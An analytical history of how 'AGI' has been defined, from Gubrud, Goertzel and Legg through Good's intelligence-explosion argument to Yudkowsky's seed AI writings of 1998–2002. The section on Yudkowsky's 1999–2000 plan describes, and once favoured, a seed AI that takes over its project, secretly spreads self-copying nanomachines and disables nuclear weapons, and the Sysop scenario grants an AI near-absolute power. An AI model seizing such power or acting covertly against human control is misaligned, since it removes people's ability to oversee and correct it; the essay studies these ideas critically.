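# Seed AI and the self-improving agent as the meaning of "AGI" in early writing on AI risk

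## Three meanings of "AGI" and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, whereas most software handles one or a few. People have used the term both for a machine that could do an accountant's job and for one that rewrites its own program until it is intelligent enough to take over the world. A machine that replaced an accountant would have to read, calculate, deal with clients and learn new tax rules, but it would not need ambitions of its own or the ability to design computers.

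The idea of a machine that takes over the world comes mainly from early writing on AI risk. From about 1999 to 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and writers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit research group renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, wrote about a single goal-directed system that would improve itself until it could outmatch everyone else. They used the terms "seed AI" and "superintelligence", and increasingly "AGI". Meanwhile, AI researchers used "AGI" for the goal of a research field, and others came to use it for machines that can do most paid work. An argument about AGI in one of these senses applies to another only with a further premise, such as that any machine good enough for office work will soon be good enough to redesign itself.

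### Where the name came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the earliest known definition of AGI. The paper is about how the balance between armed states would change if factories could copy themselves molecule by molecule and computers could think. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, and one section near the end covers AI. He defined advanced AGI as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. Such systems must be able to replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle, but they need not be conscious or work the way a brain does.

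Gubrud worried about an arms race. People slow down preparations for war because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being forced into fights they think are senseless, and an automated war machine would have none of those limits. If self-copying factories could double in number every fifteen minutes or so, a state that started one doubling late would face forces twice the size of its own, so each side would want to start first. In this scenario the conflict is between states, whose machines follow orders. Gubrud also thought it unlikely that any nation would ever gain a decisive lead.

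Gubrud's paper discusses self-improvement as a forecast, some paragraphs after the definition. AI systems with human-level knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers to improve themselves, and do it better than people. Gubrud connected this prospect with Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on a "technological singularity". He found it frightening, and the prospect of such AI systems at war with each other even more so. The oldest definition on record therefore does not include self-improvement, although Gubrud thought it likely.

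The name spread instead from a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. The book was about AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", and its working title was "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls thinking that title too controversial and emailing friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred "Strong AI", but that implied everyone else's programs were weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General" had the advantage of alluding to the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

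In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the popularity of the term "AGI" to frustration with a field that had narrowed to single tasks, such as playing chess, as IBM's Deep Blue did. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative, which implied that some researchers were pursuing real AI and the others were wasting their time. She adds that some of the supposedly narrow work, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

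### AGI as the goal of a research field

"Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", the opening chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer, 2007), contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as medical diagnosis or algebra. The editors wanted more than breadth, and their definition also mentions self-understanding and autonomous self-control. The book's catalogue description refers to "autonomous, self-reflective, self-improving, commonsensical intelligence". The book also includes a chapter by Jürgen Schmidhuber on "Gödel machines", programs that he described as optimal self-improvers.

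Some of the extra meanings attached to "AGI" were in AI researchers' own description from the start, so risk writers did not add them all to a more modest idea. The description neither mentions nor implies world power, though, since a self-improving program might stay in a laboratory and get better at proving theorems. Researchers also described AGI in more than one way. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the theory of AGI, describe it roughly as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, and say the field has yet to settle on a precise definition.

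Legg and his former supervisor, Marcus Hutter, gave the most exact statement of the research-programme sense. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews psychologists' definitions of intelligence, summarises them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expresses that phrase mathematically.

Their set-up has two parties that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to say "one" every time. With biased coins a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Chess, a puzzle or an exam fits the same mould. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

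$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The remaining factor is a weight that depends on $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so success in an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as equal success in one with a 20-bit description. The weighting builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, because an agent that tries simple hypotheses first will do well in the environments that count most.

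Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it collects a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter think that a crude learner, which only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, would outscore it. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so $\Upsilon$ is mainly a definition, and any practical test can only approximate it.

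This definition includes goals. Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent in the abstract without wanting anything, but reply that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. Their agent always tries to collect reward, and each environment determines what earns it, so its goal might be to win a game in one test and to solve a puzzle in the next. Such an agent need not have a lasting aim for the world. It has some autonomy because it picks its own actions within a test, but the definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside it, so a person pressing keys would also count as an agent.

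$\Upsilon$ does not require self-improvement. AIXI earns the maximum score with a fixed rule for turning past experience into the next action. The formula also sets no minimum score for AGI, so it ranks machines without determining which of them are AGI. It does favour one trait of the risk writers' machine: because $\Upsilon$ measures success at getting reward, an agent near the maximum must be very good at achieving its goals, almost whatever they are. Whether such an agent would have power over actual people depends on its goals and what it has access to, and the formula specifies neither.

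A more recent version of the research-programme sense drops the formula and compares machines with people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, which appeared in October of that year, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built up from a century of test results. It gives ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score:

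- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100% means AGI.

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 got none. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken them, so these scores are more useful for showing how the measure works than for judging the state of AI in December 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the equal weights are a choice. The total can also mislead, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new long-term memories.

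This definition requires no self-improvement, no autonomy and no goals beyond those in the test questions. It includes planning, but only as the skill of working out a sequence of actions that leads to a given goal. Hendrycks and colleagues use separate terms for the more alarming properties. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly better AI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Superintelligence", a term they take from Bostrom, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They write that strategically relevant kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI, which implies that these kinds are not part of AGI by definition. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, makes this separation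 even though he takes the danger seriously.

### AGI as a worker

In the economic sense, AGI is a machine or set of machines that can do most paid human work. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a test for this in his 2005 magazine article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He offered it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in written conversation. To pass Nilsson's "employment test", AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and progress is measured by the share of those jobs they can do acceptably. His lecture slides give as examples financial examiner, receptionist, computer programmer, meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, and roofer's helper.

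That list already separates the economic sense from the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which deliberately excludes physical skills and specialised know-how. A machine could score 100% and still be unable to work as a roofer. Conversely, a thousand narrow programs and robots might together do most of the jobs in an economy without any one of them being general. Nilsson preferred to build general systems that could learn one job after another, as people do, but a test that counts jobs cannot distinguish such systems from a collection of narrow ones.

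The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" means that AGI need not be a single machine. "Highly autonomous" requires independence, but it is the independence of a good employee, who needs little supervision and still works on what the employer wants done. "Outperform" also sets a high bar, since a merely adequate replacement for human workers would not meet it.

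In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) agree with the Charter's emphasis on what a system can do rather than how it does it. They object to its use of economic value because some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and because a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it, which law or custom may prevent however capable the system is. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a measure that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, $100 billion in profit, because the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

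In their own scheme, Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on performance and breadth together. "Competent AGI" has to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and they think this level fits most earlier definitions. They place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at the 99th percentile. Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to "agent", a fully autonomous AI. More capable models make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use, and might build an AGI without letting it act alone. The paper also lists self-improvement among the things that some people speculate AGI systems might be able to do. Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, co-wrote the paper and so helped to remove autonomy from the definition.

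### The strategic actor and Good's intelligence explosion

In the strategic-actor sense, AGI is a single goal-directed system, meaning one that chooses actions by their expected effect on the outcomes it aims at. It can improve itself and gain power over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute called a design for such self-improvement "seed AI". Bostrom's terms for the power were "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level.

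Behind this lies an older argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. It takes up one paragraph of a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
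3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition. If people managed to design the first such machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to design a better one, unless the first was already near the limit of what is possible. The argument depends mainly on step 4. Good leaves the reader to infer that the better machines will also be better designers, so the step repeats. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the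 next 2.5, and so on. The improvements never stop, but their total never reaches 20. For a runaway, each gain has to increase the ability to make further gains by enough to keep the steps from shrinking like this.

The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", the claim that within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) remarks that many people "question Good's unquestionable", and he treats the size of the returns as an open problem. That seems right, because Good gave a reason to expect some improvement but left open how large or fast it would be.

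Good's argument also starts from a machine much more capable than one that could replace an accountant. A machine can be general, or able to do most jobs, and still be worse at designing computers than the best human teams. Good's reasoning applies to AGI in the research-programme or economic sense only if we also assume that such a machine would go on to surpass those teams, or would speed them up enough to have the same effect.

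Good's paragraph mentions neither a single agent nor a takeover. The first machine designs "machines", in the plural, which might belong to many owners and serve many purposes. The paragraph does not require the machine to have aims about the world, and machines could leave human intelligence far behind without removing human beings from power. In the last clause, Good even imagines the machine telling people how to keep it under control.

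Good had already considered the danger. His 1959 paper *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* described the explosion and predicted that people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings". The idea of a takeover is older still. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, quotes Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage "to take control". Like Good, Turing wrote of machines in the plural.

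Later writers often leave out Good's final condition. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but Yudkowsky and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* both end the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make". James Barrat, in a piece carried by Gizmodo, complains about this and notes that writers also omit the opening sentence of Good's article, where Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Leaving out the condition probably did little harm to the risk writers' own thinking. Yudkowsky, for example, notes in the paper where he quotes Good that whether an AI's great power is good or bad depends on its goal system. But a reader who sees only the shortened version will miss that Good's claim was conditional.

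Another change bears more directly on the meaning of AGI. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, but Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise him as proposing that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter". A designer and its successors can be many systems, with different owners and perhaps different aims, whereas a machine that improves itself remains one system.

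## Seed AI at the Singularity Institute, 1999–2002

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a machine he hoped to build, one that makes itself smarter instead of designing a smarter successor. In November 1999 a contributor to a futurist mailing list scoffed at the idea that seed AI might become humanity's nemesis. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* that he had invented the term and explained what it meant. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture, the plan by which its parts fit together. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure". By that he meant nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule and could presumably make better hardware too.

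Yudkowsky did not intend this as a warning. He agreed there was no nemesis to worry about and objected only to the suggestion that seed AI would not be self-aware, arguing that it would need a model of itself to rewrite itself. A few months earlier, in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, he had thought that a "bad" AI that was a serious threat would be fairly hard to design, because an AI with strange motivations should never get as far as independence. His definition of seed AI includes no aim beyond greater intelligence and no contest with humans.

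### A reply to Max More

The term is a little older than that message. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, announced a half-finished design document that had "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. He credited the philosopher Max More with provoking it. More did not doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow immediately. He was questioning a bridging premise, a claim needed to get from AGI in one sense to AGI in another, and Yudkowsky worked out the idea of seed AI in trying to supply one.

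Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered More by relating three quantities. Power is the computing hardware that the AI has. Efficiency is the amount of intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence then feeds back into efficiency, because a more intelligent AI can better optimise its own code. He put most of this in words, but it is easy to write down. Let $I$ be intelligence and $e$ efficiency, and hold the hardware fixed. A small gain in intelligence comes back as a further gain, multiplied by

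$$k = \frac{\partial I}{\partial e} \cdot \frac{de}{dI}$$

Here $de/dI$ is how much more efficient the AI can make itself with a little more intelligence, and $\partial I/\partial e$ is how much more intelligent the extra efficiency makes it. If $k$ stays well below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the one before and the AI stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If $k$ is 1 or more, the gains continue. He called the point where this begins the "Transcend Point", and guessed that an AI would reach it when it came to understand its own architecture, probably before it was as intelligent as a person.

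Yudkowsky thought that an AI with all human abilities would already be well past human level, because it would also have a computer's speed. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, wondering how to get a queen to some square and finding that a million moves had been checked in a fraction of a second. But he took seriously More's doubt that AI would get past human level. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, he wrote, so perhaps they have all run into the same universal barrier, which would make human level a reasonable guess for where AI would stop. He replied that brains do not redesign themselves, so the human plateau may only reflect the limits of evolution. He still allowed that a seed AI could stay at human level for years, up to a limit of ten, if the three quantities happened to stand in just the wrong relation.

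The economist Robin Hanson asked where such estimates came from, if not from analogy with other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky replied in September 1998, in effect, that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work. He rejected analogies because nature contains no self-enhancing intelligence. In another message in the exchange, he wrote that evolution optimises people, so "A" improves under the influence of "B", whereas in a seed AI "C" optimises "C". His correspondent there objected that AIs would also be subject to evolutionary selection. By October, Hanson was asking for clarification of "what appears to be a muddled argument", in a message quoted by Yudkowsky (1998), in *[Fwd: AI big wins]*.

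Hanson had reason to challenge the argument, because neither factor in $k$ had been measured and a design on paper is weak evidence about either. The argument gives the condition for a runaway, and it improves on Good's version in one respect, since it allows for the process to stop and identifies what would stop it.

### EURISKO as a forerunner

Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists had dreamed of self-improving software since the field began. Yudkowsky kept returning to the example of EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find promising ideas, and it could improve its own way of searching by applying the heuristics to themselves. Yudkowsky regarded it as the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI,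 and pointed to its results in fields from game-playing to computer chip design.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO did not take off because it could improve its heuristics within a field that someone had already set up for it, but could not program itself to deal with new fields. This was one reason he expected architecture to be the bottleneck. He later conceded that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but complained that researchers had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its parts.

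The example helps clarify the meaning of AGI because it shows that self-modification does not require general intelligence. EURISKO modified itself to some effect, but nobody would say that it could handle the range of tasks an educated adult can. A program that can modify itself may also run out of improvements to make.

### The plan of 1999 and 2000

In June 1999, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the machine. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that he first needed massive hardware, volunteer programmers and the will of the computing community. He was also designing a new programming language. He included all of this in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long document that he revised into 2001. Its purpose was to bring about a smarter-than-human intelligence by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He set these dates in order to get there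 before a war with nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and did not think they were the most likely dates. Gubrud had also feared such a war, but Yudkowsky saw AI as a way to avoid it.

The plan was surprisingly commercial. Volunteers would write the programming language, Flare, and an open-source AI framework, Aicore. Companies would adopt Aicore because it made ordinary software cheaper to write and debug. Copies around the world would then share what they learned through a "Planetary AI Pool", so that a useful technique discovered in one word processor could be used in others. Later versions would understand and optimise their own code. Only after that, a research project would finish Elisson, the seed AI itself, which would start out less intelligent than a person. If Elisson showed enough promise, the project would quietly spend a couple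 of million dollars renting the best available supercomputer for a few days.

Yudkowsky argued that the last step would need one machine because the Pool would have no intelligence of its own. It would greatly increase the computing power available for tweaking bits of code, but no participant would be smarter than the best machine in it. He thought the shared improvements would lack the necessary spark of creativity, but he did not rule out that they would set off a runaway before Elisson, and he wanted safeguards in case they did. His argument is open to question, since many programs of equal ability can together solve problems that none would solve alone, as people do. Yudkowsky set out his own view of why people work that way in 2002.

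Most of what makes Elisson a strategic actor appears in the final stage. Yudkowsky expected that once Elisson neared human intelligence, it would pass through that range quickly, take over leadership of the project and develop nanotechnology. For this, the project would keep a small basement laboratory with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that the work would take the AI a couple of days, but added that he was no expert in nanotechnology and might be completely wrong. Tiny machines would then spread and multiply in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. An outside observer would call this a takeover, but Yudkowsky saw it as a rescue, after which people would stop dying.

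In July 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute. In a new note at the top of the document, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not intend to work in the open, and that the timeline had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI built by "a private research team". He kept the older plan, in which much of the early self-improvement would have happened across an industry, as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than expected. The picture of one team with one machine was therefore partly a decision about how to do the work, based on his belief that seed AI would take fewer resources than he had previously thought.

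Yudkowsky was at his most confident that spring, when he released a new version of the design document. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," wrote Yudkowsky (2000) in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. His summary in the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* was more sober. It said the document was about how to build a general intelligence, "along with the specific issues" that arise in making a self-modifying or seed AI. The programmer Hal Finney doubted one of the main ideas, a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as directly as the human visual cortex perceives shapes. In *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Finney (2000) could not see how it would do more than parse code and make local improvements, which existing software already did. He argued that anything more required a deep understanding of what the code was for, and therefore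 the intelligence that the cortex was supposed to help create.

### Designing for the worst case

By mid-2001, Yudkowsky no longer treated a dangerous AI as a remote possibility. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he wrote that both success and failure could have unlimited consequences and that humanity's future was at stake. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that benefits people, does not harm them, and keeps behaving this way however capable it becomes.

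Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on what counts as a "conservative" assumption. For a company planning a toll bridge, a conservative revenue forecast assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a conservative engineering plan assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, it is conservative to assume slow progress when forecasting AI, but fast progress when trying to make AI safe. The following table restates his comparison.

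| Subject | Cautious assumption for a forecaster | Cautious assumption for a designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI improves | Slowly, with help from people or practice in the real world | Quickly and under its own direction, perhaps with no human input or outside experience |
| What it needs to get started | Intelligence close to a human's | Only the ability to modify itself, without general intelligence |
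| Time taken | Months or years to pass human level | Hours or weeks to reach superintelligence |
| What Friendliness must survive | Small changes in the AI's abilities and outlook | Drastic changes in both |
| Power | The AI lives within the world economy and must cooperate with people, whatever its goals | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology, and people have nothing to bargain with |
| Mistakes | Someone can switch off the first version | The first version to pass human level must contain no mistake that people cannot undo |

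The right-hand column describes something very close to the strategic actor, but as a design load, like the trucks on the bridge, which an engineer plans for without having to believe they are coming. Yudkowsky added that an AI controlling traffic affects a few million lives, whereas one with nanotechnology affects billions, so by simple arithmetic a 0.1% chance of the more powerful AI should count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. He did not apply this arithmetic strictly, but thought it showed why likelihood should not be the only consideration. He also warned against making too many such assumptions, because anyone can add them until the design problem has no solution.

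He then presented the worst case as his forecast too. He pictured an extremely powerful AI after an "ultrarapid takeoff", a very fast passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability, because he thought it was "actually the most likely scenario". His default scenario was one seed AI that becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology as fast as physical processes allow. It would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought this followed directly from the greatest possible speed of self-improvement.

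There is a good case for designing with a fast, powerful AI in mind, but it does not support the forecast. The forecast needs evidence about how self-improvement actually goes, and Yudkowsky relied on his accounts of seed AI, which was still only a design. The step from speed to power also needs more premises than he stated: that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, that thinking rather than laboratory work limits its development, and that nobody else has a comparable AI when it arrives.

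In a second table of assumptions, Yudkowsky listed a "monolithic, singleton AI" as the assumption that is *not* conservative for Friendly AI. The cautious designer assumes many AIs with different goals, perhaps forming a society or even evolving, and assumes that one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. A designer who assumes a single AI has only one goal system to get right. Yudkowsky thus expected an AI whose speed and power made the designer's task harder, but he also expected only one, which made it easier. His engineering caution cannot explain why he expected a single AI, because it would have led him to assume many.

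He did keep forecasts and design assumptions apart when he listed milestones for the Institute's own project. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, divided the work into three stages:

1. Build general intelligence, while the program modifies itself unintelligently in the manner of EURISKO.
2. Get the AI to use its general intelligence to understand and rewrite its own design, down to the machine code.
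3. Raise its skills to human level, mainly by teaching, or give it more hardware.

He wrote that a cautious forecaster should expect human-style intelligence only in the third stage and after a great deal of work, while a designer of Friendly AI should allow for a hard takeoff in the second stage or even the first. He guessed that the takeoff would start once the AI had human-style intelligence but well before it equaled a human. He defined "hard takeoff" here as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. This definition has no time limit, and such a process might take years, so the weeks or hours in the table are a separate assumption.

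The milestones also give an idea of how far away seed AI was. One was for the AI to form a concept of "three billiard balls" and then of "three". Yudkowsky guessed that it could learn to play tic-tac-toe somewhat before that.

*Creating Friendly AI* gives the machine goals as well. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a thermostat, which steers a room towards 73 degrees. A mind does this by picturing the world as it is and as it should be, then choosing actions that it expects to lead from one to the other. He claimed that "any real-world AI" would work this way. The alternative he considered was an AI that takes whichever option comes first alphabetically. Its actions would cancel out, and it would soon wreck itself if it could rewrite its own code. This example rules out arbitrary choice, but it is a poor test of his claim because a system could also behave coherently by following good rules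 or habits, without steering the world towards any one state.

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI might well use its power. He called the first such machine the "Transition Guide", because it would develop dangerous technologies safely on humanity's behalf. Under his "Sysop Scenario", it would become something like an operating system for all the matter in human space and make it physically impossible to kill or harm anyone without their consent. Some readers thought no truly friendly AI would accept so much power. He replied that they were confusing having physical power with using it as human dictators do, and that people mistrust power because they evolved to abuse it, and an AI would not have evolved that way. He was relying on the AI's goal system to prevent abuses of power, as checks and balances do among people.

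### What self-improvement adds to general intelligence

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave the fullest account of how a seed AI would work. He wrote it as a chapter for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were then calling "Real AI", so the idea of seed AI and the name AGI appeared in the same volume. The chapter defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Most of it is about the general intelligence that has to come first, and only the last part discusses what might happen afterwards.

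Yudkowsky stressed that a seed AI, despite its name, would not be something small and simple that grows by itself. An AI needs some intelligence before it can help to build itself. At first it would understand only small parts of its own program, and the programmers would have to give it clear measures of success to work towards. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

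He then distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, something of roughly constant ability works on a growing stock of material. His main example is human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so the stock grows faster and faster, but human brains have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. Human evolution is another example. Each adaptation for language or intelligence opened the way to others, but the process of evolution itself did not improve. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver better at improving. Yudkowsky thought that no known natural process worked this way. He concluded that the history of culture cannot show that a seed AI would grow at least exponentially in its early stages, or that it would grow no faster than exponentially later.

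One successful self-improvement does not start a runaway process either. Suppose the AI rewrites the part of itself that handles memory. The new part is partly the AI's own work, so if the programmers make the AI smarter in some other way, it may improve its memory again. That second improvement need not make a third possible. While the AI is responsible for only a few small components, these effects are small compared with the programmers' work.

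To say how far along an AI was, Yudkowsky laid out several scales, each divided into what he called epochs. One of them compares the AI's contribution to its own development with the programmers':

1. The AI only optimises code. A programmer with the AI gets no further than a programmer with an ordinary optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do.
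2. The AI improves a handful of its components, but too little to speed the work up noticeably.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work, and nearly all overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity.
4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it, or there are more of them, or they think faster.

The list ends there. Yudkowsky himself noted that it omits the next stages, in which the AI would contribute as much as the programmers and then more. He left them out because AI researchers considered the subject taboo. He ended his other scales early too. His scale for overall intelligence goes from "tool-level" through "prehuman" to "infrahuman", with no entry for human-equivalent or beyond. He wrote that a general kitchen robot might count as a prehuman chef, but a toaster oven would not. His scale for recursive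 improvement ends where the AI sometimes makes itself smart enough to notice new improvements, just before it could continue without programmers.

These scales are useful because they treat self-improvement as a matter of degree, and one could place a present-day AI laboratory on them. An AI could advance further on one scale than on another, for example by taking over much of the programming while people still supplied all the important ideas. A further scale, for how well the AI understands its own design, addresses part of Finney's objection. On that scale, understanding the purpose of a piece of code is one step above merely transforming it, and Yudkowsky agreed that no AI at the time had reached that step.

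### The ladder, and why the AI would not stay human-level

Whether improvement runs away depends on the answer to what Yudkowsky called the "ladder question", which is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. He compared it to a row of dominoes, where the spacing matters much more than the size of the first domino. The factor $k$ from his earlier argument expresses the same idea numerically. When $k$ is 0.9, the whole chain of improvements is worth ten times the first one. At 0.99 it is worth a hundred times the first, and at 1 it has no limit. A small error in estimating $k$ can therefore turn a modest forecast into an enormous one, or the reverse.

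Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast progress would be afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with his statement the year before that an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely scenario. In the 2002 chapter he used the uncertainty as a reason to take an early runaway seriously. It is a sufficient reason for that, but it does not make an early or fast runaway probable.

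He was much surer that an AI would not stay at human level for long, and gave several reasons. Humans are probably just the first species intelligent enough to wonder about such things, so their level is not a special limit on minds. Machines have different hardware and are designed differently, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if every route to greater intelligence closed to them at exactly that level. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip of 2002 could carry out billions of sequential steps in that time. An AI could also expand its computing power. Over some five million years, evolution tripled the human line's brain size relative to the body and doubled the prefrontal part relative to what a primate with a brain that large would normally have, for a sixfold increase in prefrontal capacity. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, as it did then, a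 sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. He concluded that AI might remain below human level or above it, but would not remain "human-equivalent".

This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling at human level, but a weaker one against a long stay there. More's doubt was about the word "immediately", and progress can be slow even without a barrier, for instance if each gain takes more research than the last. Yudkowsky himself had allowed up to ten years in 1998. If he was right, though, AGI in the economic sense would be a passing stage, and a machine able to do an accountant's job would soon be replaced by something far more capable.

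Yudkowsky even thought that self-improvement might start before that stage. He believed people are bad programmers because nothing in their evolution prepared them for it, and he compared writing code to painting one dot at a time without a visual cortex. An AI with a sense for code might therefore program better than people while remaining worse at most other things, so it could begin rewriting itself without ever having been able to do an office worker's job. He also asked how a human-equivalent AI built by people could be unable to master a programming problem that people had already solved. As with Good's argument, the answer depends on whether the AI is the equal of one programmer or of the whole team that built it. Yudkowsky's scale of contributions allows for this by mentioning the number of programmers.

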